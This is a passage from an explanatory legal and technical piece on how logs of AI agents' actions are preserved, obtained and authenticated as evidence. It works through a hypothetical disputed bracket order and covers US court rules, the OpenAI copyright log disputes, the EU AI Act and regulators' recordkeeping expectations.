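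Features with reassuring names on other platforms may not do the same job. AWS calls its 90-day event history "immutable", meaning that customers cannot change it, but this gives an outsider nothing to check. The signature field in Anthropic's reasoning blocks contains encrypted reasoning, not a signature over the session's events. To find out whether a vendor signs its exports, a customer can ask for the public key and instructions for checking a file. If the vendor has neither, the customer should treat the export as unsigned and hash it on arrival.

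### Three versions of the order log

Suppose the buyer could bring any of three versions of the bracket log to court, all with the same contents. The trial is in November 2028, and the judge is sceptical of computer records.

| Version | When an edit could leave no mark | What the buyer needs to prove | The supplier's best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that the engineer opened and saved | From the order until trial, about two years | How she downloaded the file, who had access and what the software changed | Somebody edited a cell |
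| Original export, hashed on November 20 and the hash sent to the supplier | The seven days before the download | That the exhibit matches the hash, and how she downloaded the file | Somebody changed the trace before she downloaded it |
| Log that the runtime signed when it wrote each entry | Before signing, or later by somebody with the key | Whose key it was, who could use it and how to check the signature | The entry was wrong from the start, or other entries are missing |

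The judge would probably admit all three if the buyer's witnesses were credible and the supplier had no specific evidence of tampering. The spreadsheet would need the most explanation, because spreadsheet software can reformat times, drop leading zeros and round long identification numbers without anyone intending it. If the call identifier in the exhibit no longer matches the one in the supplier's records, the supplier's lawyer can point to a real alteration, and the engineer will have to explain why the other columns are still right.

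Hashing the original export brings the most improvement for the least effort. It takes a few seconds, needs no help from the vendor, and shortens the period when the log's integrity is in doubt from about two years to a week. The buyer could shorten it further by exporting traces every night.

The signed log also removes most of that week, but the buyer must still call witnesses to connect the public key to the vendor and explain who could use the private key. A jury might also wrongly take the signature as proof that the entries are true.

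### When the supplier's records matter more than a signature

The supplier can hardly dispute figures that its own system records under order PO-55812. Their match with the log's order entry supports that entry even in a crude spreadsheet, because the buyer had no access to the supplier's system and the supplier had no reason to help the buyer forge a log.

US courts routinely authenticate electronic records this way. The U.S. Department of Justice describes *United States v. Simpson*, in which prosecutors offered a printout of chats between an undercover agent and somebody who called himself "Stavron". He had given the agent the name B. Simpson and a home address that matched the defendant's. In Simpson's home, police then found the contact details that the agent had sent to "Stavron". An appeals court held that this was enough to authenticate the printout. In *United States v. Safavian*,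 a judge let the jury compare emails of unclear origin with others that had already been authenticated. The buyer could similarly compare the acceptance email in its trace with the copy in the supplier's mailbox.

Matching records can outweigh a signed log that contradicts them. Suppose the vendor's signed log showed an order for 500 brackets, but the supplier's order record, its automatic confirmation in the buyer's inbox and the trucking company's delivery note all showed 5,000. A sensible judge would conclude that the agent ordered 5,000 and that the runtime recorded the wrong number before signing the log.

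Rewald and Simon, in an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes, call corroboration "the ultimate defense" because digital information is so easy to manipulate. They also warn against demanding too much corroboration. Some agent actions leave no outside record, and a court that required one would exclude reliable evidence as well as unreliable evidence.

The matching records need to be independent of each other. If a clerk at the supplier copied the order from the agent's email into the supplier's system, an error in the email would also appear in the order record. The two records would still show what the agent had sent, but not that the ordering tool had worked, and their times might differ by hours.

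Corroboration also supports only the log entries that the outside record confirms. A dishonest buyer would have no reason to alter the order entry, which the supplier can check. The buyer would instead delete the night-shift colleague's approval or add a 5 percent limit to the manager's instruction, because the supplier has no record of either. The exact match on price and quantity could then make the whole file look more trustworthy than it was.

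Those entries most need a signature made on the night of the order. If the log has no such signature, the buyer should support the entries with the record of the instruction in its own purchasing application, and with testimony from the manager and the colleague. The supplier's lawyer can cross-examine both about what they typed and clicked.

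## What changes when the vendor holds the record

The purchasing manager and her colleague can testify about what they typed and clicked, but neither knows how the platform turned that into log entries. The people who know work for the vendor. The vendor also decides how long the record is kept, who can delete it and who gets a copy.

### From the order to the trial

Suppose the buyer rejects the supplier's invoice on November 18, the supplier sues in March 2027, and the trial begins in November 2028. By then, less evidence would remain outside the two companies' own systems.

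| Date | Event | What happens to the records |
|---|---|---|
| November 13, 2026 | The agent places the order | The platform vendor stores the session, and the model provider may keep its own copy of prompts and outputs |
| November 18 | The buyer refuses to pay | Both companies should now expect a lawsuit and keep their evidence |
| November 20 | The engineer downloads the export | Sign-in logs expire on the free tier of Microsoft's identity service |
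| December 13 | None | Sign-in logs expire on Microsoft's paid tiers, and a 30-day copy at the model provider may expire too |
| March 2027 | The supplier sues | The session survives if nobody at the buyer has deleted it |
| November 2028 | The trial begins | The same, provided the buyer has kept its account |

The Microsoft periods come from Robinson, who notes that customers can avoid these losses by sending the logs elsewhere.

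The buyer's own staff are probably the biggest danger to the session. An engineer who deletes old sessions to tidy the account could destroy the main evidence without knowing about the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company removes deleted API content (data sent through its programming interface) from its systems within 30 days. A buyer who regrets a deletion should contact the vendor at once, though the vendor may not be able to restore anything.

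### How long the platforms keep agent records

Vendors keep an agent's session so that the agent can resume work and the customer can review it. Many also keep prompts and outputs for about a month to check for misuse. That second copy is for the vendor's own use, so a customer may not be able to get it.

The table draws on OpenAI's data-control terms, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and a notice from AWS.

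| Service | What the vendor keeps | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted agents | Session data until the customer deletes them, and safety logs for up to 30 days | Not available |
| OpenAI's models, called by a customer's own agent through the Responses interface | Responses for at least 30 days by default, and safety logs for up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Transcripts until the customer deletes them | Only if the customer hosts the agents and stores the transcripts itself |
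| Anthropic's models, called by a customer's own agent | No conversation content by default, but at least 30 days' worth for Claude Fable 5 and later Fable models | On request for older models, and by special permission for the newest |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and outputs, inside Amazon's systems | For eligible customers' internal use until December 31, 2026 |

When Google operates the service, customers need to check Google's own terms. Anthropic refers them to Google's retention documents, and data from the newest Claude models stay in Google's environment.

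Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers zero data retention for agents it hosts, so zero retention mostly concerns companies that run their own agent and rent only the model. Such a company's own log may be the only full record of what the model received. If the buyer had run its own agent with zero retention and logged only metadata, nobody could later prove from the provider's files that the prompt contained the 5 percent limit.

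The arrangement also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. A litigant can't rely on either exception, since an ordinary order for brackets should never trigger one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disagreed about whether providers need to keep a copy of customer data for safety monitoring of their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers 30 days of data essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI announced a system that looks for such patterns while the data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Anthropic now plans a similar option, described in its *Covered Models*,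 which would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and is due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. If these systems spread, a subpoena to the model provider may produce nothing readable, and opposing parties will have to seek the records from the customer.

### Demanding the log from the buyer

In a federal lawsuit, Civil Rule 34 lets the supplier demand data in the buyer's "possession, custody, or control." The session is stored on the vendor's machines, so the dispute is over whether the buyer controls it. Federal courts in California require a legal right to obtain the data on demand, while those in New York require only the practical ability to get it, a test that may cover data the vendor would send to a good customer who asked. Most states have a similar rule, so the issue would also arise if the bracket case went to state court.

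A trace that the buyer's engineer can download passes either test. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal judge went further and held that the city controlled old text messages that only its service provider, SkyTel, still had. Detroit had rented the service for its officials and, as the customer, could consent to the messages' release. The judge told the plaintiff to request them from the city instead of subpoenaing SkyTel. By that reasoning, the buyer can't refuse to produce a trace just because the vendor stores it.

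Vendor-held telemetry consists of the operating records that a vendor collects about its own service, such as the history of changes to the runtime's code and the list of employees who opened the stored session. These records would help an expert decide whether to trust the trace, but the buyer probably has no control over many of them, and only the vendor can produce them.

### Subpoenas and the Stored Communications Act

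Either side can subpoena the vendor under Civil Rule 45 or the state equivalent. The subpoena can demand documents and require the vendor to choose someone to testify on listed topics, such as how the runtime writes its entries and who can edit them. This is the main way to get a knowledgeable witness if the vendor won't volunteer one. If the vendor objects and a federal judge still compels it to comply, the judge must protect it from significant expense. In a dispute over a $57,000 order, a judge might allow two hours of questions but not an inspection of the source code.

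The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. The Act has some exceptions, but none for civil subpoenas. It lets a provider give non-content records to a private litigant, so the supplier might learn from the vendor that the agent called the ordering tool at 02:16 but not what price it sent.

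The buyer's consent usually solves this. If the buyer refuses, the supplier can ask the judge to order the buyer either to produce the data or to consent to the vendor releasing it, as in *Flagg*.

It is unclear how much of an agent's session the Act covers. The email to the supplier is plainly a communication, but a request to a pricing database is harder to classify. The Act's protection for remote computing also applies only if the provider is not authorized to access the contents except to store and process them. A California appeals court held in 2024 that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business purposes, and the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling. An agent vendor that scans sessions for misuse could face the same argument. Until courts settle these questions, a cautious vendor will probably refuse to release contents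 without consent, because the Act lets customers sue over wrongful disclosure.

### When somebody deletes the log

Civil Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic data in federal cases. It applies only if a party should have preserved the data for a lawsuit it was in or expected, and lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps. The judge then considers the following:

1. If other evidence can restore or replace the data, the rule allows no penalty.
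2. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
3. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the data may the judge presume that they were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case against that party.

Suppose the buyer's clean-up script deletes the bracket session in January 2027. If the engineer's November export is complete, it replaces the session and the buyer faces no penalty for the deletion. If the export is missing the page covering approvals, the supplier has lost a chance to prove that the colleague approved $11.40. The judge might then let the jury hear about the deletion, or stop the buyer from arguing that the log shows no approval.

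Because the buyer was only careless, the judge would not normally tell the jury that it may assume the lost logs would have hurt the buyer's case. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York confirmed that this instruction requires intent. New York state courts can allow the inference after negligent destruction, so the choice of court could matter a great deal.

Intent can usually be proved without a confession. If a manager deleted only this session, out of hundreds of older ones, the day after receiving the supplier's first threatening letter, a judge could infer that the manager meant to destroy evidence. Anthropic keeps its Activity Feed, which compliance staff can query, for six years. The buyer should find out whether the feed records deletions, because its entries could still exist after the session is gone.

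A vendor's routine deletion can still hurt the customer. The rule's drafters recognised that a cloud service may fail through no fault of a party, but added that courts may need to ask how far the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. If a customer knew that its sign-in logs were deleted after seven days, realised on day five that a lawsuit was likely and did nothing to save them, it would have a poor excuse for the loss. The customer would probably face no penalty when the model provider's safety copy expired, since it had no control over that copy.

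Rule 37(e) also does not penalise a company for data it never recorded, but a court can order a party to start keeping data its system would otherwise discard. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a California magistrate judge ordered the operators of a file-sharing site to save user data that passed only briefly through their server's memory.

The rule binds only the parties to a lawsuit. A vendor that is neither a party nor under subpoena usually has no duty to save evidence for its customer's case, unless it has promised to.

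### The fight over OpenAI's logs

The best-documented dispute over vendor-held AI records began when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs, but asked why the company couldn't separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say whether it would. On May 13, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users or privacy laws called for deletion.

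The order covered the consumer and Team versions of ChatGPT and the ordinary API. According to OpenAI, it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as API customers with zero data retention. If a manufacturer's agent called OpenAI's models through the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would therefore have had to preserve the agent's prompts for a lawsuit that didn't involve the manufacturer.

District Judge Stein upheld the preservation order in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. He thought it was permissible to infer that some users might delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The parties later agreed to end the duty, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from it as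 of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. The agreement left both sides' duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged.

By then, the publishers were also seeking a sample of 20 million older chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes it as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business and API customers. OpenAI (2025) argued that handing it over would be disproportionate to the needs of the case and invade users' privacy. It proposed to search for relevant chats itself. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs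 in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), alleged that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after they sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs, and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. OpenAI had to replace about 5 percent of the 20 million chats in the sample because the originals had been deleted. Its first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable." As sanctions, the publishers asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were mischaracterising events and complaining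 about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Even if OpenAI wins, the dispute shows how slowly a court can secure a vendor's records. The *Times* wrote to OpenAI about preservation in January 2024, and the order came almost 16 months later, long after a 30-day log would have expired. Redaction could also make an agent log useless as evidence. If the vendor removed names from the bracket trace to protect privacy, the trace could no longer show who set the limit or who approved the price.

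Outsiders also struggle to check what a vendor says about its own systems. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, gave the court five written declarations, some of which described searching the logs as slow and expensive. Wang found him poorly prepared at his first deposition and ordered a second. The publishers say he then admitted that OpenAI had long had the necessary search tools. They have a strong interest in reading his testimony that way, but a small company with one subpoena would probably never have obtained a second deposition.

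OpenAI told the court that it did not control the Enterprise logs. If other vendors take the same position, their business customers will have trouble arguing that the vendor, not the customer, should have preserved a session.

### What *Heppner* means for privilege

A vendor's custody can also affect what a company may withhold from its opponent. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence. He included information from his lawyers and later gave them the reports. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

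Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that prosecutors could read a defendant's chats with Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not protect the chats because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The judge added that Heppner had waived any privilege in his lawyers' information by typing it into Claude. Work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own initiative.

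Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied ordinary privilege principles in the ruling and did not hold that using AI automatically waives privilege. Business terms often promise more confidentiality than the policy he relied on. For example, OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer agrees. Rakoff also accepted that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if counsel had directed its use.

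The bracket trace was never privileged, wherever it was stored, because the agent produced it while buying parts, not while seeking legal advice. But if the buyer's engineer opens the session in December and asks the agent whether the company is liable, the question and answer become part of the same vendor-held history, and the supplier could demand them. The buyer's lawyer should direct any such analysis in writing, under a contract that keeps it confidential, and run it in a separate account. The buyer should also deny its purchasing agent access to the legal department's mailbox, so that the agent doesn't send privileged emails to a model provider.

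### A neutral witness with a product to defend

In the dispute between buyer and supplier, the vendor is close to a neutral witness. It has nothing to gain from either price, $10.50 or $11.40, and it created the record routinely before anyone disagreed. The buyer could delete the session but probably couldn't rewrite it. If a vendor employee confirmed this, it would answer the supplier's suspicion that the buyer edited the trace, at least for the period before download. The supplier may point out that the buyer pays the vendor, but one customer's subscription is a weak motive for forging a log.

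If somebody suggests that the platform dropped the 5 percent limit from the text the model received, the vendor's record of what its software did becomes evidence against the vendor. The vendor would hold the best proof of any fault in its own system, as Fujitsu did with Horizon's audit data. It could protect itself without falsifying anything, by letting a log expire on schedule, interpreting a request narrowly, or signing a certificate that covers times and tool names but not the summary step.

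If the buyer sues the vendor, the court gains more power over the vendor, because Rule 34 then applies to the vendor's own telemetry and Rule 37(e) applies if the vendor loses that data. A buyer who suspects the platform should therefore warn the vendor in writing of a possible claim, because the vendor should then expect a lawsuit and preserve the relevant data. However, the vendor's engineers will probably stop answering informal questions and refer the buyer to the vendor's lawyers.

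Records from outside the vendor's control, including receipts signed by other services, reduce the buyer's dependence on the vendor. On the question of the limit, however, the buyer still needs either the vendor's evidence or its own copy of the model's input.

### Copies, contract terms and escrow

The most useful precaution is to copy each log entry off the platform as soon as it is written. Anthropic is testing an export that sends records in OpenTelemetry's format to a service the customer chooses. After delivery, the data are outside Anthropic's control and follow that service's retention rules. The customer could choose storage that blocks edits and deletions for a fixed period, and have someone outside the purchasing department control access to it. A later deletion on the platform would then do little harm.

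The copy can't correct what the vendor's software recorded wrongly or left out. It also gives opponents more records to examine. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* recommends storing the record of actions separately from the model's reasoning, keeping the actions for at least 12 months and the reasoning for as short a time as possible. Separating them is sensible, but a 12-month minimum is too short for purchasing records when the other side may have four years to sue.

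Contract terms can cover what a copy can't, such as access to the vendor's staff. A buyer with enough bargaining power might ask for something like this:

```
After written notice of a dispute, the vendor will:
1. stop deletion of the listed sessions within two business days,
   including any copies kept for safety monitoring;
2. export them in full, with a hash of each file;
3. provide a signed certificate describing how the platform
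   records and stores them, and who can change them;
4. make a qualified employee available to testify, at a fixed rate;
5. keep the software's change history for the same period.
These duties continue for four years after the contract ends.
```

The certificate should follow the wording of Federal Rules of Evidence 902(11) and 902(13). The two-day limit matters because some records are kept for only a week. A contract term that gives the buyer a right to its logs also strengthens the argument that the buyer controls them, which makes its duty to preserve them clearer.

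Such promises don't bind the judge, who may still find the certificate inadequate. If the vendor breaks them, the buyer can sue for damages, but the money won't restore the log, and many software contracts cap the amount. Small customers usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but they can read the retention rules before connecting an agent to anything valuable and set a reminder for the shortest deadline.

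Under an escrow arrangement, a neutral company holds material and releases it when an agreed event occurs, such as a dispute or the vendor's bankruptcy. Software customers have long used escrow for source code. For agent logs, the vendor could deposit each night's encrypted records along with the version of the runtime that produced them. The escrow company could then testify that it received the files on a given date and that nobody had changed them since, more convincingly than the buyer or the vendor could.

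Escrow adds a fee, another company with access to sensitive data, and possibly another target for subpoenas. The escrow company also has only what the vendor deposits, so it can't tell whether a session is missing. A bank that lets agents move millions of dollars might find escrow worthwhile. For a company buying brackets, a nightly export and a timestamped hash would give much of the same protection for far less money.

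## What regulators and prosecutors ask of agent records

A company that exports its agents' traces every night has to decide what to include and when to delete the exports, because for most agents no regulator has specified either. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logs from the AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

### Which agents need logs under the AI Act

The bracket agent would not be high-risk even if the buyer were a German company. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, in which AI can affect safety. Neither annex covers buying steel parts, so the Act would not require the buyer to keep the trace.

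But if the manufacturer used a hosted agent to shortlist job applicants at a plant in Germany, that agent would probably be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and ranking applicants usually involves profiling.

Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. Its logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

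- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the company that supplies the system to monitor it once it is on the market
- helping the company that uses the system to monitor its operation.

The level of detail a log needs depends on the system's purpose. Article 12 does not specify whether a hiring agent's log must include the arguments or results of each tool call, or a recruiter's approvals.

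Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, has a fixed minimum for what its logs must contain. They must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, presents similar items as the minimum for high-risk systems generally. This misreading could leave a company with a poor log, because a hiring agent could record all of these items and still omit most of its tool calls.

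Article 12 does not mention digital signatures or reasoning traces. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The manufacturer could base that explanation on its hiring criteria and the applicant's data, which would probably be safer than relying on the model's reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect why the agent rejected her.

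*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs miss. For example, approval times could show that a recruiter confirmed 50 rejections in a minute, but not whether she knew she could overrule the agent. Article 12's emphasis on monitoring gives the argument some support, but Article 12 doesn't list records of roles, delegation or oversight, so a supplier could reasonably read it more narrowly.

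### Six months for logs under a company's control

Article 19 of the Act requires the provider, which markets the system under its own name, to keep the system's automatic logs. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, which uses the system. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

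The Act does not define control. A session that the manufacturer can download, archive or delete is probably under its control, so its staff should not delete the session after a month. The manufacturer probably does not control the vendor's private operating records.

It may also be unclear who the provider is. Vendors usually sell agent platforms for general use rather than for hiring. Under Article 25, a customer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The customer would then be responsible for the system's logging capabilities, even though it can't change the vendor's runtime. The vendor would have to cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets authorities fine companies that breach the cooperation duties. A customer should therefore check the vendor's terms before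 using a general agent for hiring.

A company that supplies only the model is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring system, so Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep the prompts.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a lawsuit. If the agent rejects an applicant on January 10, 2028, the minimum period ends on July 10, perhaps before she has found a lawyer. A regulator could decide that a hiring system's purpose calls for a longer period, but a careful company would base its own period on how long applicants have to sue.

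### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on July 27, and warns companies not to treat the postponement as a broad pause. The new dates are:

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for Annex III uses, such as hiring | From December 2, 2027 |
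| New systems in products covered by Annex I | From August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The exemption for older systems will probably cause disputes about hosted agents. A vendor may replace the model several times a year while keeping the product's name and purpose, and it is unclear whether a new model alone counts as a significant change in design.

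The amendment also gave the European Commission's AI Office more power over records. With some exceptions, the office supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. This could include an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. The office can order the vendor to keep all data and documents that the office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act.

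Such an order could stop a vendor from deleting logs on schedule, but it would not necessarily help a rejected applicant. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise customers outside the vendor's corporate group.

The amended Act lists "Agentic AI" among its codes for the kinds of technology that independent assessment bodies may examine, but the code does not make an agent high-risk.

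### Two standards for logging

Two standards give engineers more detail than Article 12 provides. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems generally. It describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and a shared structure for recording events. Companies should use it with a risk management system. ISO circulated a draft for a vote in 2025.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act. The EU gave delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

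These standards are voluntary. Once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A vendor that claims to follow either document should name the exact version, since drafts can change.

This presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act. It does not establish that a particular log is genuine, unlike the presumptions that eIDAS attaches to qualified seals and timestamps. A vendor whose logging meets the standard could still face the accusation that an employee changed the hiring log before trial.

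### When a vendor withholds evidence from an injured consumer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive can make withholding a log costly for a vendor. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet.

Suppose a hosted agent that manages a family's heating turns off the boiler during a frost. The pipes burst, water ruins the floor, and the owner sues the vendor. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the vendor's trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the vendor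 might have to turn thousands of log entries into a readable timeline.

If the vendor does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption. The owner must still prove her damage and show that the defect caused it, although the directive lets courts presume causation in some cases.

The European presumption is tougher on a vendor than US Rule 37(e) because it does not require proof of intent. But it applies only to relevant evidence that the defendant has, so it probably would not cover a log that expired on schedule before anyone complained.

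The owner might then have two other arguments. First, the court may presume a defect if a law required the product to keep logs and the product had no means of doing so. The directive's introductory text gives this as an example of a breach of safety rules. Second, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the owner shows that the defect or link is likely. A vendor without logs would have trouble rebutting either presumption.

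Owners generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years. A vendor that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have to defend itself without them.

The directive would not help the buyer with the unwanted order for $57,000 of steel brackets, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for injuries, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they do not use professionally.

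### The Justice Department's "reliable account"

US federal prosecutors have no list of required log fields either. In a memorandum of December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells them what to consider when they assess a company's compliance program. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct* that the memorandum supplements the department's existing policies on prosecuting companies. It uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence", but relies on a legal definition of AI broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools, including an agent that buys brackets.

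The memo's "reliable account" covers instructions, decisions, warnings and the actions people took. Warnings might not matter in a civil dispute over price, but they would matter a great deal if the supplier turned out to be under sanctions. If the buyer's screening software had sent an alert about the supplier ten minutes before the order, the trace could show that the agent ordered anyway. Prosecutors would also want to know who received the alert, when that person read it and whether anyone tried to stop the delivery.

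Agent records could affect whether anyone is found criminally liable. According to Robinson, the memo accepts that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors still have to prove the mental state that the offence requires, which for some offences can include wilful blindness. An alert that a manager opened and dismissed would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than one left unread in a shared mailbox.

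To answer the memo's question of whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions, the buyer could give the records of one order to an employee who had no part in it. She would have to connect the manager's instruction, the trace, the email and the supplier's order number without asking the engineer who built the agent. If she could not do this in a week with everyone cooperating, the buyer would probably struggle to do it during an investigation.

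Another question in the memo is whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. That depends partly on speed, because some sign-in logs expire after seven days. Robinson reports that two days after the memo, the FBI advised organisations dealing with AI-driven intrusions to preserve such records.

The memo also tells prosecutors to examine a company's choice of zero data retention, including whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A buyer that ran its own agent under zero retention would have a good answer if it stored every prompt and tool result itself, but a much weaker one if it stored only metadata and the agent had authority to spend $57,000 overnight. A company might choose zero retention to comply with privacy law, and it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat that reason.

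The memo creates no new legal duties, so an unsigned log does not breach it. But a company that cannot explain what happened may find it harder to persuade prosecutors that its controls worked, which can affect whether they charge it. Smalley quotes the memo's warning that telling a system to "follow the law" does not by itself establish effectiveness. By the same reasoning, the manager's 5 percent limit would be better evidence of control if the buyer could show that software enforced it.

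In its announcement, the Department of Justice says it wants its assessments to be predictable. The memo's flexibility makes that harder, because two prosecutors could disagree about whether the same trace gives a reliable account. A fixed list of fields would be more predictable, but it would fit some agents poorly and quickly become outdated.

Existing recordkeeping laws still apply. For example, US sanctions rules require companies to keep full records of covered transactions for ten years. If those rules covered the bracket order, the buyer could not use the memo to justify deleting its records sooner.

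### New York's questions about reasoning and consent

On the day of the Justice Department's memo, New York's Department of Financial Services asked banks, insurers and other interested parties about AI agents that deal with consumers. According to Robinson, the department's questions include how firms document an agent's reasoning and a consumer's authorisation, and how they keep both as evidence. These questions go further than the AI Act's logging article, which does not mention reasoning.

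The request covers four areas: uses, benefits and risks; data use and training; agents' actions and controls; and cybersecurity. It does not require firms to log anything. Replies are due by February 16, 2027, and Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that they will inform future policy.

Who has the evidence depends on whether the agent belongs to the financial firm or to its customer. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a better savings rate, and it locks her money away for five years. If the bank supplied the agent, the bank can store her instruction and the agent's tool calls. If she used another company's agent, the bank may see only a sign-in and a transfer. The other company then has the instruction that would settle whether she agreed to the five years, and the bank may have no right to see it.

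Firms will also find the question about reasoning hard to answer, because the main vendors usually let them read only summaries of an agent's reasoning. If New York later required firms to keep the reasoning, it would have to specify whether a summary was enough. It might do better to require firms to keep the customer's exact words, the terms the agent showed her and her confirmation.

New York's cybersecurity regulation requires many licensed firms to maintain systems that can reconstruct material financial transactions, and to keep those records for five years. This rule could apply to some agents' transactions. For the savings transfer, the bank's ordinary transaction record might be enough to reconstruct how the money moved, but not to prove what the customer had authorised.

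### An older model from the securities industry

US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and themselves, have long had stricter rules on the integrity of their records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how they keep required records, such as orders and business communications. For 25 years, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. A 2022 amendment, in effect since 2023, also lets firms use a system that allows changes, provided the system keeps a complete audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original record.

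Applied to the bracket order, the audit trail might contain these entries:

```
version 1   2026-11-13 02:16:41   created    unit price 11.40   runtime
version 2   2026-11-15 10:02:17   modified   unit price 10.50   j.smith
```

The audit trail allows the second entry, which unalterable storage would have blocked, but keeps the old price, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it. This gives an investigator more than a hash chain, which would reveal the change but not the original price.

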